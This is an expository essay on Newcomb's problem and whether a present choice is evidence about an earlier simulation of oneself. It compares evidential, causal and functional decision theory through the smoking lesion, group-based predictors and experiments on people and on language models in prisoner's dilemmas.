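# Copies, Predictors and the Past: Whether a Present Choice Is Evidence About an Earlier Simulation of Oneself

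## Newcomb's problem, copies, and three ways to suppose a different choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from each option. Its main rules agree in ordinary life. They give different answers when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction before the agent chooses, because the choice is then correlated with a past event that it did not cause. In the purest cases, the predictor uses a copy of the agent to make the prediction.

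Suppose that a laboratory scans your brain on Monday. On Tuesday, a predictor runs the scan as a program and gives the simulated you a choice in a simulated room. There are two boxes, a transparent one with $1,000 in it and an opaque one, and the simulated you may take either the opaque box alone or both. If the program takes only the opaque box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 into a real opaque box; if it takes both, she leaves the real box empty. On Wednesday, with the contents already fixed, you walk into the real room, knowing all of this, and face the same choice. With earlier subjects, the simulation matched the person's choice 99 times in 100, as often for those who took one box as for those who took both. Assume that you know you are the person and not the program, though the program may well have assumed that it was the person too.

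Apart from the scan, this is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in a 1969 essay. According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), that essay introduced philosophers to the puzzle. Nozick left the predictor's method open. In a later commentary, printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick suggested that the predictor could be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. He also closed a loophole by having the opaque box left empty for anyone the predictor expects to choose by some random event. He gave no figure for the predictor's reliability and said only that the prediction is almost certainly right. The 99 per cent figure is the one Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*.

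| Your choice | Opaque box full (predictor expected one box) | Opaque box empty (predictor expected both) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box ("one-boxing") | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes ("two-boxing") | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most people find the answer obvious, but they disagree about what it is. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 89 took one box and 37 took both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four thought no such predictor could exist, and five proposed to cheat. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, by contrast, 39 per cent of professional philosophers favoured two boxes and 31 per cent favoured one.

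### The dominance argument

As the table shows, if the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. The predictor has left and the box is either full or empty, so you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes in either case. An option that does better in every possible state of the world *dominates* its rival, and it seems clear that nobody should choose a dominated option.

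To make the point more vivid, Nozick supposed that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone has been looking in for a week. That person can see either a million dollars or an empty box, and the observer's presence does not seem to change what you should do.

The dominance argument depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the two states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, so neither option dominates. Many of the letter-writers concluded that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the probability of each state is the same whatever one does, which is not true of the states "full" and "empty". Nozick had stated this principle in 1969 in order to reject it, because of a case about a man who does not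 know which of two men is his father.

One of the man's two possible fathers carried a gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties, and the other did not. A well-confirmed theory holds that whoever inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he dies young. Suppose he picks baseball, reasoning that going to graduate school would make it likely that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about which man was his father, so the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts, but his father's identity was settled decades ago. Nozick concluded that whether dominance applies depends on whether an act influences the state, and that merely changing one's estimate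 of the state does not count as influence.

He was careful not to overstate what this proves. A clear case does not settle an unclear one just because the two look alike, since whatever makes the second unclear may also be a reason to decide it differently. A predictor who has studied how you think is not obviously comparable to a gene.

### Lewis: the copy and the predictor

The predictor can drop out of the story altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who reason in the same way, from the same considerations, and know that they do. They sit in separate rooms with no means of communication, and each must cooperate or defect. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two people who each gain by defecting and who both lose if both defect. The agent's payoffs are these, and the twin's mirror them:

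| The agent's choice | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Cell for cell, the numbers are those of Newcomb's table. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are one and the same, or more exactly that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and whoever leaves it thereby sends a million to the other. From one prisoner's point of view there are three facts:

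1. I can take a thousand or leave it.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand.

The first two conditions hold unchanged in Newcomb's problem. The third differs, because I get the million if and only if somebody predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis turned this version of the third condition into the other one in small steps, each removing something that makes no difference to the person choosing.

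The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. An early prediction matters only because it guarantees this. No one has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on the outcome of some process and that outcome could justify one. For example, a computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that loads the box, without anybody forming a belief about the choice. Lewis wrote that the model case of such a process is simulation: make a replica of me, put it in a replica of my predicament, and see whether it takes its thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. Tuesday's program is one such replica. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as my fellow prisoner.

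A reader might resist this last step, because a stranger in the next cell is a poor copy of me. Lewis replied that a poor copy is good enough. The dispute between the two conceptions of rational choice arises as soon as the copy's choice matches mine slightly more often than chance, and the formulas below give the exact figure. If the resemblance is too weak for that, everyone agrees that I should take the thousand.

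By this argument, someone who would cooperate with a twin because like-minded people tend to choose alike should also one-box against a reliable predictor, and vice versa. The argument does not show whether to cooperate and one-box or to defect and two-box. Lewis took the thousand in both problems, however reliable the predictor and however certain the partners were that they would choose alike.

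### Two formulas

Both of the standard theories are theories of expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by a probability, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares write the common form as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o comes about on the supposition that the agent does a. The hooked arrow is a placeholder. The theories disagree about what to put there.

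In **evidential decision theory** (EDT) it is ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given the act:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

An agent who follows this rule chooses the act that would be the best news. In **causal decision theory** (CDT) the agent holds fixed everything that the act does not cause:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

Here do(a) is an operation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to a, recalculates everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves the rest of the world-model unchanged. An older version, in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), uses the probability of the conditional "If I were to do a, then o would happen". Both versions lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

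Let R be the predictor's accuracy: the probability that the prediction matches the choice, given either choice. Count a dollar as one unit of utility, and suppose that the agent is not already certain what she will do, since conditional probabilities need both acts to be possible. The evidential calculation is then

- one-boxing: R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R
- two-boxing: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R

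The first exceeds the second when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005. At R = 0.99 the totals are $990,000 and $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first of these in their account of the evidential agent, a slip, since the same sum appears correctly later in their paper.)

Lewis's version of the threshold is more general, because he let the predictor be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. Let A be the probability that the prediction is right if I take the thousand, B the probability that it is right if I leave it, and r the value of the thousand as a fraction of the value of the million. In millions, the expected value of leaving the thousand is B, and that of taking it is r + (1 − A). Leaving it is therefore better when A + B is greater than 1 + r, or when the average of A and B exceeds (1 + r)/2. With r at 0.001, this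 threshold is 0.5005 again. If the first thousand matters to me more than its share of the million, r and the threshold both rise, and at r = 0.1 the threshold is 0.55. A predictor who fills the box for everybody has no predictive ability by this measure. She is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so the average is 0.5 and an evidential agent takes both boxes.

The causal calculation needs only p, the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Her act does not cause the box to be full or empty, so p is the same in both lines:

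- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more at every value of p, and R does not appear in the calculation. This is the dominance argument in arithmetic form. A causal agent who understands her own reasoning will conclude that the predictor has understood it too, and will expect the opaque box to be empty. She still takes both boxes, and in the other problem both she and her twin defect.

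Two-boxers do not deny that they end up poorer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich*, Lewis records the one-boxers' taunt, which asks why two-boxers are not rich if they are so smart. He answered that if he had taken one box, he would have been a thousand dollars poorer than he was after taking both. The economist William Bamberger, one of Nozick's correspondents, made the same point by objecting that one-boxers compare the average winnings of the two groups, when the question is what one person would get from each choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the act she expects, however people reach their decisions, so anyone who predictably takes one box can have the million. This describes the game fairly, but Bamberger's objection still stands, because a person already in the room on Wednesday cannot change what was predictable on Tuesday, unless choosing one box in some sense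 settles that too.

### Supposing that you chose otherwise

Whether there is such a sense depends on how you imagine a different choice. Say you are about to take both boxes, and you ask how things would be if you took only one.

You might suppose that you *learn* that you took one box. You then revise your opinion of everything that tends to accompany that choice, and conclude that Tuesday's program very probably took one box too and that the box is probably full. EDT uses this kind of supposition.

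Or you might change only the act and keep everything before it the same, including whatever the program did on Tuesday. CDT uses this supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares show that it differs from the first even without a predictor. In their example, an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, you will suspect that she had a good reason, such as someone nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she actually took the $100, then changing only her act to taking the $1 would have left her $99 poorer.

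A third possibility is to change the output of the procedure that produced the act. In timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of the abstract computation it runs. Its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), has the agent pick the output of its decision function that would have the best results, counting the effects wherever something computes or models that function. If we suppose in this way that the agent takes one box, Tuesday's program does too, because it ran the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the two choices subjunctive dependence to distinguish it from causation.

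With R at 0.99 the three suppositions yield these values:

| What you suppose | Tuesday's program | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| You learn that you chose otherwise (EDT) | Probably chose otherwise too | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Your act alone is different (CDT) | Did whatever it did | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| The procedure's output is different (TDT, FDT) | Gave the different output too, barring error | $990,000 | $11,000 |

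The first and third rows agree here, but for different reasons, and they disagree in other cases, such as that of Nozick's would-be academic. If he supposes that he learns he went to graduate school, he must think it more likely that he has the gene. If he instead supposes that his decision procedure gave the answer "graduate school", his father is still the same man, because no gene ever ran or modelled that procedure. An FDT agent can therefore one-box and still go to graduate school, but she must explain how a fixed procedure could have given an output that it does not give.

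### Two questions

The Wednesday case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether your choice is evidence about what the program did on Tuesday, and the second is whether that evidence should guide your choice.

Causal decision theorists usually accept that an act can be evidence about things outside your control, but deny that you should consider this evidence when deciding. Gallow's *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* (2020) describes this as the orthodox position. In a letter to Lewis, Stalnaker (1980) accepted that someone who has just two-boxed should bet against finding the million, and that someone who has just one-boxed should bet on finding it. But he wrote that this gives the two-boxer no reason for regret, since acting differently would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". In his paper on causal decision theory,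 Lewis called letting such evidence guide the choice "an irrational policy of managing the news". An evidential decision theorist accepts that the act is evidence and considers that evidence when deciding. An FDT agent also takes the program into account, but she does so because she thinks they share a procedure, not because her act is good news about it.

Even the first yes is open to doubt, as Nozick noted in a 1969 footnote about his own example. If the gene inclines people towards scholarship, the man's preference for the academic life should already be as strong a sign of the gene as his choosing it. He knows what he prefers before he chooses, so his decision may give him no further evidence about whether he has the gene.

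## When a choice is evidence about an earlier prediction

Nozick questions what the man can learn from his choice of career that he did not already know. A choice is evidence about an earlier event when you were more likely to make that choice if the event happened than if it did not. Neither has to cause the other. For example, a wet street is evidence that your neighbour's roof is wet, because rain falls on both.

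The strength of the evidence depends on how closely the choice and the event are correlated. Suppose the scan in the laboratory was perfect, Tuesday's program received the same inputs you receive on Wednesday, and neither you nor the program has any randomness. Then you can take one box only if the program did, and anyone who learns your choice also learns the program's, whatever they believed beforehand.

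Suppose the scan loses some detail, so that the program's choice differs from yours one time in a hundred, whichever choice you make. The chance that the program took one box is then 99 per cent if you take one box and 1 per cent if you take both. How much your choice changes the chance that the opaque box is full depends on what you expected to choose. If you thought you were equally likely to take one box or both, that chance was 50 per cent, and taking one box raises it to 99 per cent. If you were already 90 per cent sure you would take one box, it was about 89 per cent (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01), and taking one box adds only about ten percentage points.

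A predictor doesn't need a copy of you if she can detect a trait that influences your choice. Your choice is then evidence about the trait, and the trait is evidence about her prediction.

### The smoking lesion

The usual model of a shared trait is the smoking lesion, a fictional medical case. Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but only because a certain lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same holds among people without it. Susan would rather smoke, whether or not she is going to get cancer.

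If Susan smokes, she has to think it more likely that she has the lesion, and so more likely that she will get cancer. An evidential agent who takes the correlation at face value, and who dreads cancer much more than she enjoys smoking, will abstain. A causal agent will smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. Ahmed thinks it is clear that Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees.

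The correlation disappears once Susan knows whether she has the lesion:

P(cancer | smokes, lesion) = P(cancer | abstains, lesion)

and likewise without the lesion. The lesion *screens off* smoking from cancer, which means that for someone who knows about the lesion, smoking is useless as further evidence about cancer. Evidential decision theorists usually explain in this way why Susan should smoke. According to their "tickle defence", she can feel her craving for cigarettes before she decides, and the craving already contains whatever bad news the smoking would have brought.

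### A predictor who goes by group

A predictor could use a trait in the same way. Suppose half of all people belong to group A, whose members take one box 80 per cent of the time, and the other half belong to group B, whose members do so 20 per cent of the time. The predictor knows which group you belong to and nothing else about you. She fills the opaque box if you are in A and leaves it empty if you are in B.

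If you do not know your own group, your choice is evidence about it. Of every 100 people, 50 belong to A, and 40 of those take one box. Another 50 belong to B, and 10 of those take one box. So 40 of the 50 one-boxers belong to A and find the million. By the same count, 40 of the 50 two-boxers belong to B and find the opaque box empty. The predictor's accuracy R is therefore 0.8, and an evidential agent calculates:

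- one-boxing: 0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 0 = $800,000
- two-boxing: 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = $201,000

If you know your group and its rate, you can work out what is in the box before you choose.

| What you know | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The two rates, but not your group | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| You belong to A, where 80% take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You belong to B, where 20% take one box | $0 | $1,000 |

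Given your group, your choice is no further evidence about the contents of the box, so an evidential agent now takes both boxes, just as a causal agent does, and gains $1,000. The predictor is still right about 80 per cent of people, but you cannot apply that figure to yourself. If you belong to A, her prediction is certain to be right if you take one box and wrong if you take both.

For this reason Neal counts a Newcomb problem as genuine only if nothing the participant knows should change her probability that the prediction is correct, given either choice. He uses this condition against a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) about a game show with an oracle called Cassandra. One contestant, a single parent, takes one box and wins the million. The next, a graduate student in philosophy, takes both and finds the opaque box empty. The story makes fun of her, but she mentions before choosing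 that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy student. She can see that her classmates favour two boxes, so she can infer in advance that the opaque box is empty, and taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing.

Your choice is still some evidence about the prediction if you are unsure of your group's rate. Say you know that you belong to A but have no idea whether A is the group with the 80 per cent rate or the one with the 20 per cent rate. Your choice is then a sample of one from A. Taking one box makes it 80 per cent likely that A is the one-boxing group, and the expected totals are again $800,000 and $201,000. If you were already 90 per cent sure that yours was the one-boxing group, the box is full with probability 0.97 if you take one box and 0.69 if you take both, which makes one-boxing worth about $973,000 and two-boxing about $693,000. Because the million is so much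 larger than the thousand, an evidential agent goes on taking one box until she is about 99.97 per cent sure which kind of group she belongs to.

Neal considers many such states of partial knowledge, with a predictor that is right 70% of the time. A participant who knows which of two groups she belongs to, but starts with no opinion about how either group chooses, should still put the predictor's chance of being right about her at 0.7 if the groups are equal in size. If her group makes up only a fifth of the population, that chance falls to 0.631, because a predictor can reach 0.7 overall while doing worse on a small group. Definite prior opinions can change it much more. In Neal's most lopsided example, someone in the smaller group should give the predictor a 0.769 chance of being right if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. Even then, taking one box raises the probability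 that the box is full from 0.713 to 0.769, so an evidential agent still expects to gain about $55,000 more by taking one box.

A participant's knowledge of her own thinking is harder to deal with, and Neal considers it the biggest threat to his condition. While deliberating, she might think of an unusual argument for taking both boxes and doubt that a predictor who knows only her height and schooling could have foreseen it. The predictor can reduce this doubt by keeping the categories secret, or by making them so narrow that even an odd line of thought may be common within the participant's category.

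An exact copy removes this doubt. If Tuesday's program went through your whole deliberation, it came up with the unusual argument too. There is also no separate fact about you, like membership of group A, that would reveal the program's choice without revealing yours. Anyone who worked out the program's choice from your decision procedure would also have worked out what you are going to choose.

### From the lesion to the two boxes

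Neal argues that someone with money and few scruples could set up Newcomb's problem today, though critics often object that nobody could ever face it. The experimenter would sort people by ordinary attributes, such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. She would then take a sample from each category, use faked evidence to convince those people that they face a reliable predictor, and record what they do. If the results do not support the accuracy she claimed, she would lower the claim and try again with new people until the claimed accuracy matches the results.

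The predictor may also have to randomise if she wants to be equally accurate about both kinds of chooser. In one of Neal's examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. If she predicts that everyone will do what most of their category does, she is right about 73 per cent of the one-boxers and 89 per cent of the two-boxers. If she predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one, she is right about 77 per cent of each, which is far above the threshold of 0.5005. Neal's argument requires only that we can imagine this scheme without magic. Nobody has carried it out, and he does not claim that it would certainly satisfy his condition about private knowledge.

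Neal's case for taking both boxes against such a predictor begins with the smoking lesion, where people already agree. The ordinary version is a poor test of the two theories, since an evidential agent who notices her craving can smoke too. In Neal's version, everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking does not cause cancer, because a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke found no difference in cancer rates. Outside the trial, smokers still get cancer more often. Interviewers find no difference between smokers and non-smokers in what they believe or want, so the lesion must affect how people decide. Those who have it tend to reason as a causal agent would, and end up smoking. Susan has no telltale craving to notice beforehand, so her decision is her first evidence about whether she has the lesion.

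Neal thinks she should still smoke. He compares her to someone who notices that people who make sensible decisions get cancer more often than people who make foolish ones, perhaps because a single gene affects both thinking and health. It would be odd to try to avoid cancer by making a foolish decision.

Ahmed had dismissed this kind of lesion as absurd. He argued that if it makes people smoke, it should do so even among people who have never heard of the correlation. For them the two theories agree about whether to smoke, so the lesion cannot cause smoking by making people prefer one theory to the other. Neal answers by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation. The philosopher Ellery Eells had objected that a lesion could change a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her decision rule. Neal replies that this holds only if rational people never make mistakes about decision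 theory, and fifty-seven years of argument over Newcomb's problem show that many careful people do.

Both replies are fair, but they show only that the case is possible, not that everyone will share Neal's verdict on it. People are confident that Susan should smoke in the original story, and an evidential agent can explain that confidence by the craving. Neal has removed the craving, and he admits that someone who accepts EDT might now say that Susan should abstain.

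He next considers what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction about everybody. She has found out what proportion of the population takes one box, and she fills the opaque box for every participant if more than half do and for none if fewer than half do. You know that the proportion is either 80 or 20 per cent, but not which, and you think of yourself as typical. Your choice is again a sample of one, so if you take one box, you should be 80 per cent confident that most people do and that your box is full. An evidential agent again expects $800,000 from taking one box and $201,000 from taking both, and so takes one.

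The taunt "why ain'cha rich?" does not work here. Everyone in the population finds the million or nobody does, and either way the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. It is easy to see where the $800,000 comes from if we imagine 100 participants from each kind of population:

| | Those who take one box | Those who take both |
|---|---|---|
| Population in which 80% take one box | 80 people with $1,000,000 each | 20 people with $1,001,000 each |
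| Population in which 20% take one box | 20 people with nothing | 80 people with $1,000 each |
| Average over both populations | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Two-boxers do better in each row, but one-boxers do far better on average because most of them live where the boxes are full. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Bamberger's objection to comparing averages fully applies here because nobody would have gained by taking one box.

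This case is close to the standard problem. The two populations in the table could be groups A and B, with a predictor who treats each group as a unit. One-boxers would again win more on average because more of them belong to the group whose boxes she fills. This is the strongest part of Neal's case, because it answers the appeal to average winnings without relying on intuitions about lesions.

In Neal's version of the final step, a town has been settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two communities differ in religion, diet, ancestry and reading, and some of these differences probably affect how people think about the boxes. The predictor, who is right 80 per cent of the time, may be using church membership lists, library records, restaurant bills or bowling scores. You have only a vague idea of any of this. Neal says that if you knew exactly how your choice came to be linked to her prediction,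 you would see that you should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke. That is true whatever the details are, so he concludes that you should take both boxes even when you do not know them. He suspects that one-boxers go wrong because the possible links are too many and too obscure for them to picture any clearly.

Neal applies this argument only to predictors who use categories. If the predictor simulates the participants' thoughts, Neal recommends that even a causal decision theorist take one box, because the person choosing might be the simulation.

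### The gene test

The final inference, from "take both whichever link is real" to "take both when you do not know", is the one an evidential decision theorist rejects. The philosopher John Pollock, whose 2010 paper Neal discusses, gave an especially clear version of this inference. Suppose you learn that the predictor relies on a gene. People with one variant tend to take one box, people with the other tend to take both, and she fills the box according to your variant. Before choosing, you can take a genetic test.

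If the test shows that you have the one-boxing variant, you know that the opaque box contains the million. If it shows the other variant, you know that the box is empty. In either case, you should take both boxes. Pollock regarded this as uncontroversial. He concluded that since you would take both boxes whatever the result, you should take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would waste money.

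Ahmed replied that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because she regards her act as a symptom of what is in the box only before it. Different acts can therefore be rational at the two times. Pollock's argument works only if a change in what her act is evidence for makes no difference to what she should do unless she also learns something about what the act causes. Ahmed says that assuming this amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

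Ahmed is right about the logic. The inference from "best in each case" to "best overall" is the dominance argument again, and an evidential agent accepts it only if her choice is not evidence about which case she is in. But his reply commits her to strange behaviour in the example of the two groups. Suppose she is offered a free test that reveals whether she belongs to A or B, and that accepting it is no evidence about her group. If she accepts, she will take both boxes whatever she learns, so she expects 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000, or $501,000. If she declines, she will take one box and expects $800,000. She therefore declines the test, and would pay up to $299,000 to avoid hearing the result, even though whether the money is in the box is already settled.

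Neal describes the oddity differently. In his altered lesion story, he says, an evidential agent would pay to learn whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the answer, which he calls "clearly irrational". She would do this only if paying is itself evidence that she lacks the lesion, perhaps because people with the lesion reason like causal agents and never buy the test. If paying tells her nothing about the lesion, she would rather not find out, and would abstain from smoking. Her theory lets her defend both spending money on a result that will not affect what she does and giving up a pleasure for the sake of a good sign, though both choices give anyone who does not already accept the theory a reason to doubt it.

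A report of what Tuesday's program chose would be the counterpart of the gene test. But the program had no such report when it chose, so reading one puts you in a different position from the program.

### Acting to produce good signs

People sometimes act to get good news about things their acts cannot change, whether or not this is rational. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports two experiments on this. In one, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after physical exercise. They thought the study was about the psychological and medical aspects of athletics, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). The experimenters told some of them that people who can bear the cold longer after exercise tend to live longer, and told others the opposite. After exercise, the students' tolerance changed in the direction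 they had been told was healthy. Their situation is very like Susan's, since keeping an arm in cold water longer was at best a sign of a long life, not a cause of one.

In the other experiment, 315 undergraduates each read one of two theories about which sort of voter decides the margin of victory in an election. Under the first, a student who voted could imagine that like-minded people would be induced to vote too. Under the second, her vote was no sign of how the election would turn out. A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but more students said they would vote under the first, where voting was a good sign of the outcome. Like-minded voters are very imperfect copies of one another, but these students reasoned about them much as some people reason about a twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

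The cold-water result shows that people want good signs. It only weakly supports the claim that they think it rational to produce them, and it does not show that the students had considered EDT and accepted it. Someone who knows that she is keeping her arm in the water only to look healthy has no reason to draw comfort from it, because her wish to look healthy explains the result whether or not she is healthy. To get the comfort, she has to avoid noticing what she is doing. *Effort denial in self-deception* reports a later experiment in which women changed how much pain they tolerated to produce good evidence about their future skin quality, although their ratings of their own effort suggested the opposite. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, propose that people can deceive themselves in this way only where the situation is vague enough to let them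 treat something they brought about as something they merely observed.

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tested people's reasoning more directly. In their prisoner's dilemmas, 97 per cent of players defected when they knew that the other player had defected, and 84 per cent defected when they knew that the other had cooperated. When they did not know, they cooperated more often than in either case. Many players thus violated the principle behind Pollock's argument, that you should choose an option if you would choose it whatever you found out. Tversky and Shafir reported a similar effect with gambles, but that evidence is less secure. FORRT's online replication entry, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, lists a 2021 attempt to repeat that work as having mixed results.

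After several dozen prisoner's-dilemma questions, Shafir and Tversky gave their 40 participants a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or none. The experimenters said that a program developed at MIT had been analysing each participant's answers throughout the session and had already predicted the final choice. They added that 92 per cent of those who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both. At those rates, an evidential agent expects 230 points from Box B alone and 62.5 from both boxes. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took only Box B.

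There was no such program. Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers, but Neal points out that they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. He also objects that the stakes were only about a dollar, that the participants had little time to think, and that it is unclear whether they believed the program's success rate applied to them. Ahmed suspects that the participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations, which they could have noticed for themselves. If so, their choice gave them no further evidence about the prediction, and even an evidential agent should have taken both boxes.

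Shafir and Tversky's explanation was "quasi-magical thinking": people act as if their choice could influence what is already in the box, without believing that it can. Two later experiments lend this some support. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that in the first, 84.8 per cent of 99 participants turned down a sure $1,000 because a reliable predictor would have paid a million to anyone she expected to refuse it. In the second, 66.3 per cent of 92 participants took the $1,000. For this experiment, the researchers had added a sentence explaining that a machine made its prediction from information gathered before the show, increased the comprehension questions from two to four to cover cases in which the prediction is wrong, and recruited from a different website. They suspect that the extra questions mattered most, because these made people notice that the money is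 already there or not. But they made all three changes at once, so nobody can tell which was responsible. They also excluded about 70 per cent of recruits in each experiment, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding.

The same participants also said which choice they would be happier to learn they had made if they woke up the next morning unable to remember. A causal decision theorist who takes the $1,000 should hope to hear that she refused it, since that would mean she is probably rich. Only 5 of the 61 people who took the money in the second experiment said they would be happier to learn they had refused it. Most ordinary two-boxers do not seem to separate good news from good choices as causal decision theorists do.

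Copies are a practical question for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because two agents that meet may be running on the same model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, told each how similar its opponent was on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and ran ten trials at each level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, moved to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. Among the exceptions, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, in seven trials out of ten, and not at all at the highest levels. In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice and used it to calculate an expected value, as an evidential agent would.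 In the researchers' mathematical version of this reasoning, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of the dilemma they used if each player thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to follow her in changing strategy.

Such a score is worth relying on only if it reflects how the opponent will choose. The researchers therefore told five of the models where the score came from, and in some trials it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified such a score as meaningless. Even so, when the random score happened to be 100 per cent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

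## What an agent can know about its own choice while deciding

Suppose that on Wednesday, before you act, you are already certain that you will take one box. You have then concluded that Tuesday's program very probably took one box too, and you learn nothing more by doing it yourself. A choice is evidence about a copy only for someone who could not fully predict the choice. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because the act would be evidence about the copy, so its advice depends on how much an agent can find out about her choice before she makes it.

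Some philosophers think that a rational agent can learn so much before she acts that her act gives her no new evidence. If so, EDT recommends the same acts as CDT. Others think that an agent can't assign a probability to her own choice while she is still making it, or at least that she has no use for one.

### The tickle defence

In the 1980s Ellery Eells built the point about Susan's craving into a general defence of EDT. The argument goes roughly like this:

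1. The lesion can influence Susan's choice only by influencing what she believes and what she wants.
2. A rational agent knows what she believes and wants when she decides.
3. Given that knowledge, her choice is no further evidence about the lesion. If D is a full description of her beliefs and desires, then P(lesion | smokes, D) = P(lesion | abstains, D).
4. The chance of cancer is therefore the same whichever act she considers, and EDT recommends smoking because she enjoys it.

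A calculation shows that EDT's recommendation can depend on the second step. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, people with the lesion get a fatal cancer 99 per cent of the time and people without it 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and survival $1,000,000. Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of abstainers have the lesion. If Susan knows nothing about her own desires, EDT values abstaining at $892,000 and smoking at $109,000. But suppose she notices a craving, and that 90 per cent of people with the craving have the lesion whether or not they give in to it. EDT then values abstaining at $108,000 and smoking still at $109,000, so she smokes.

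Neal challenges the first step with a version of the case in which the lesion changes how people decide but not their beliefs or desires. The second step seems too strong for real people, who are often wrong about what they want. But Eells objected that the standard story works only if the agent does not know her own desires, a strange assumption about a rational person. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the story also gives an evidential agent false information. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion. For the correlation to hold, she must live among people who decide by some other rule, and she must not know that she differs from them. They recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

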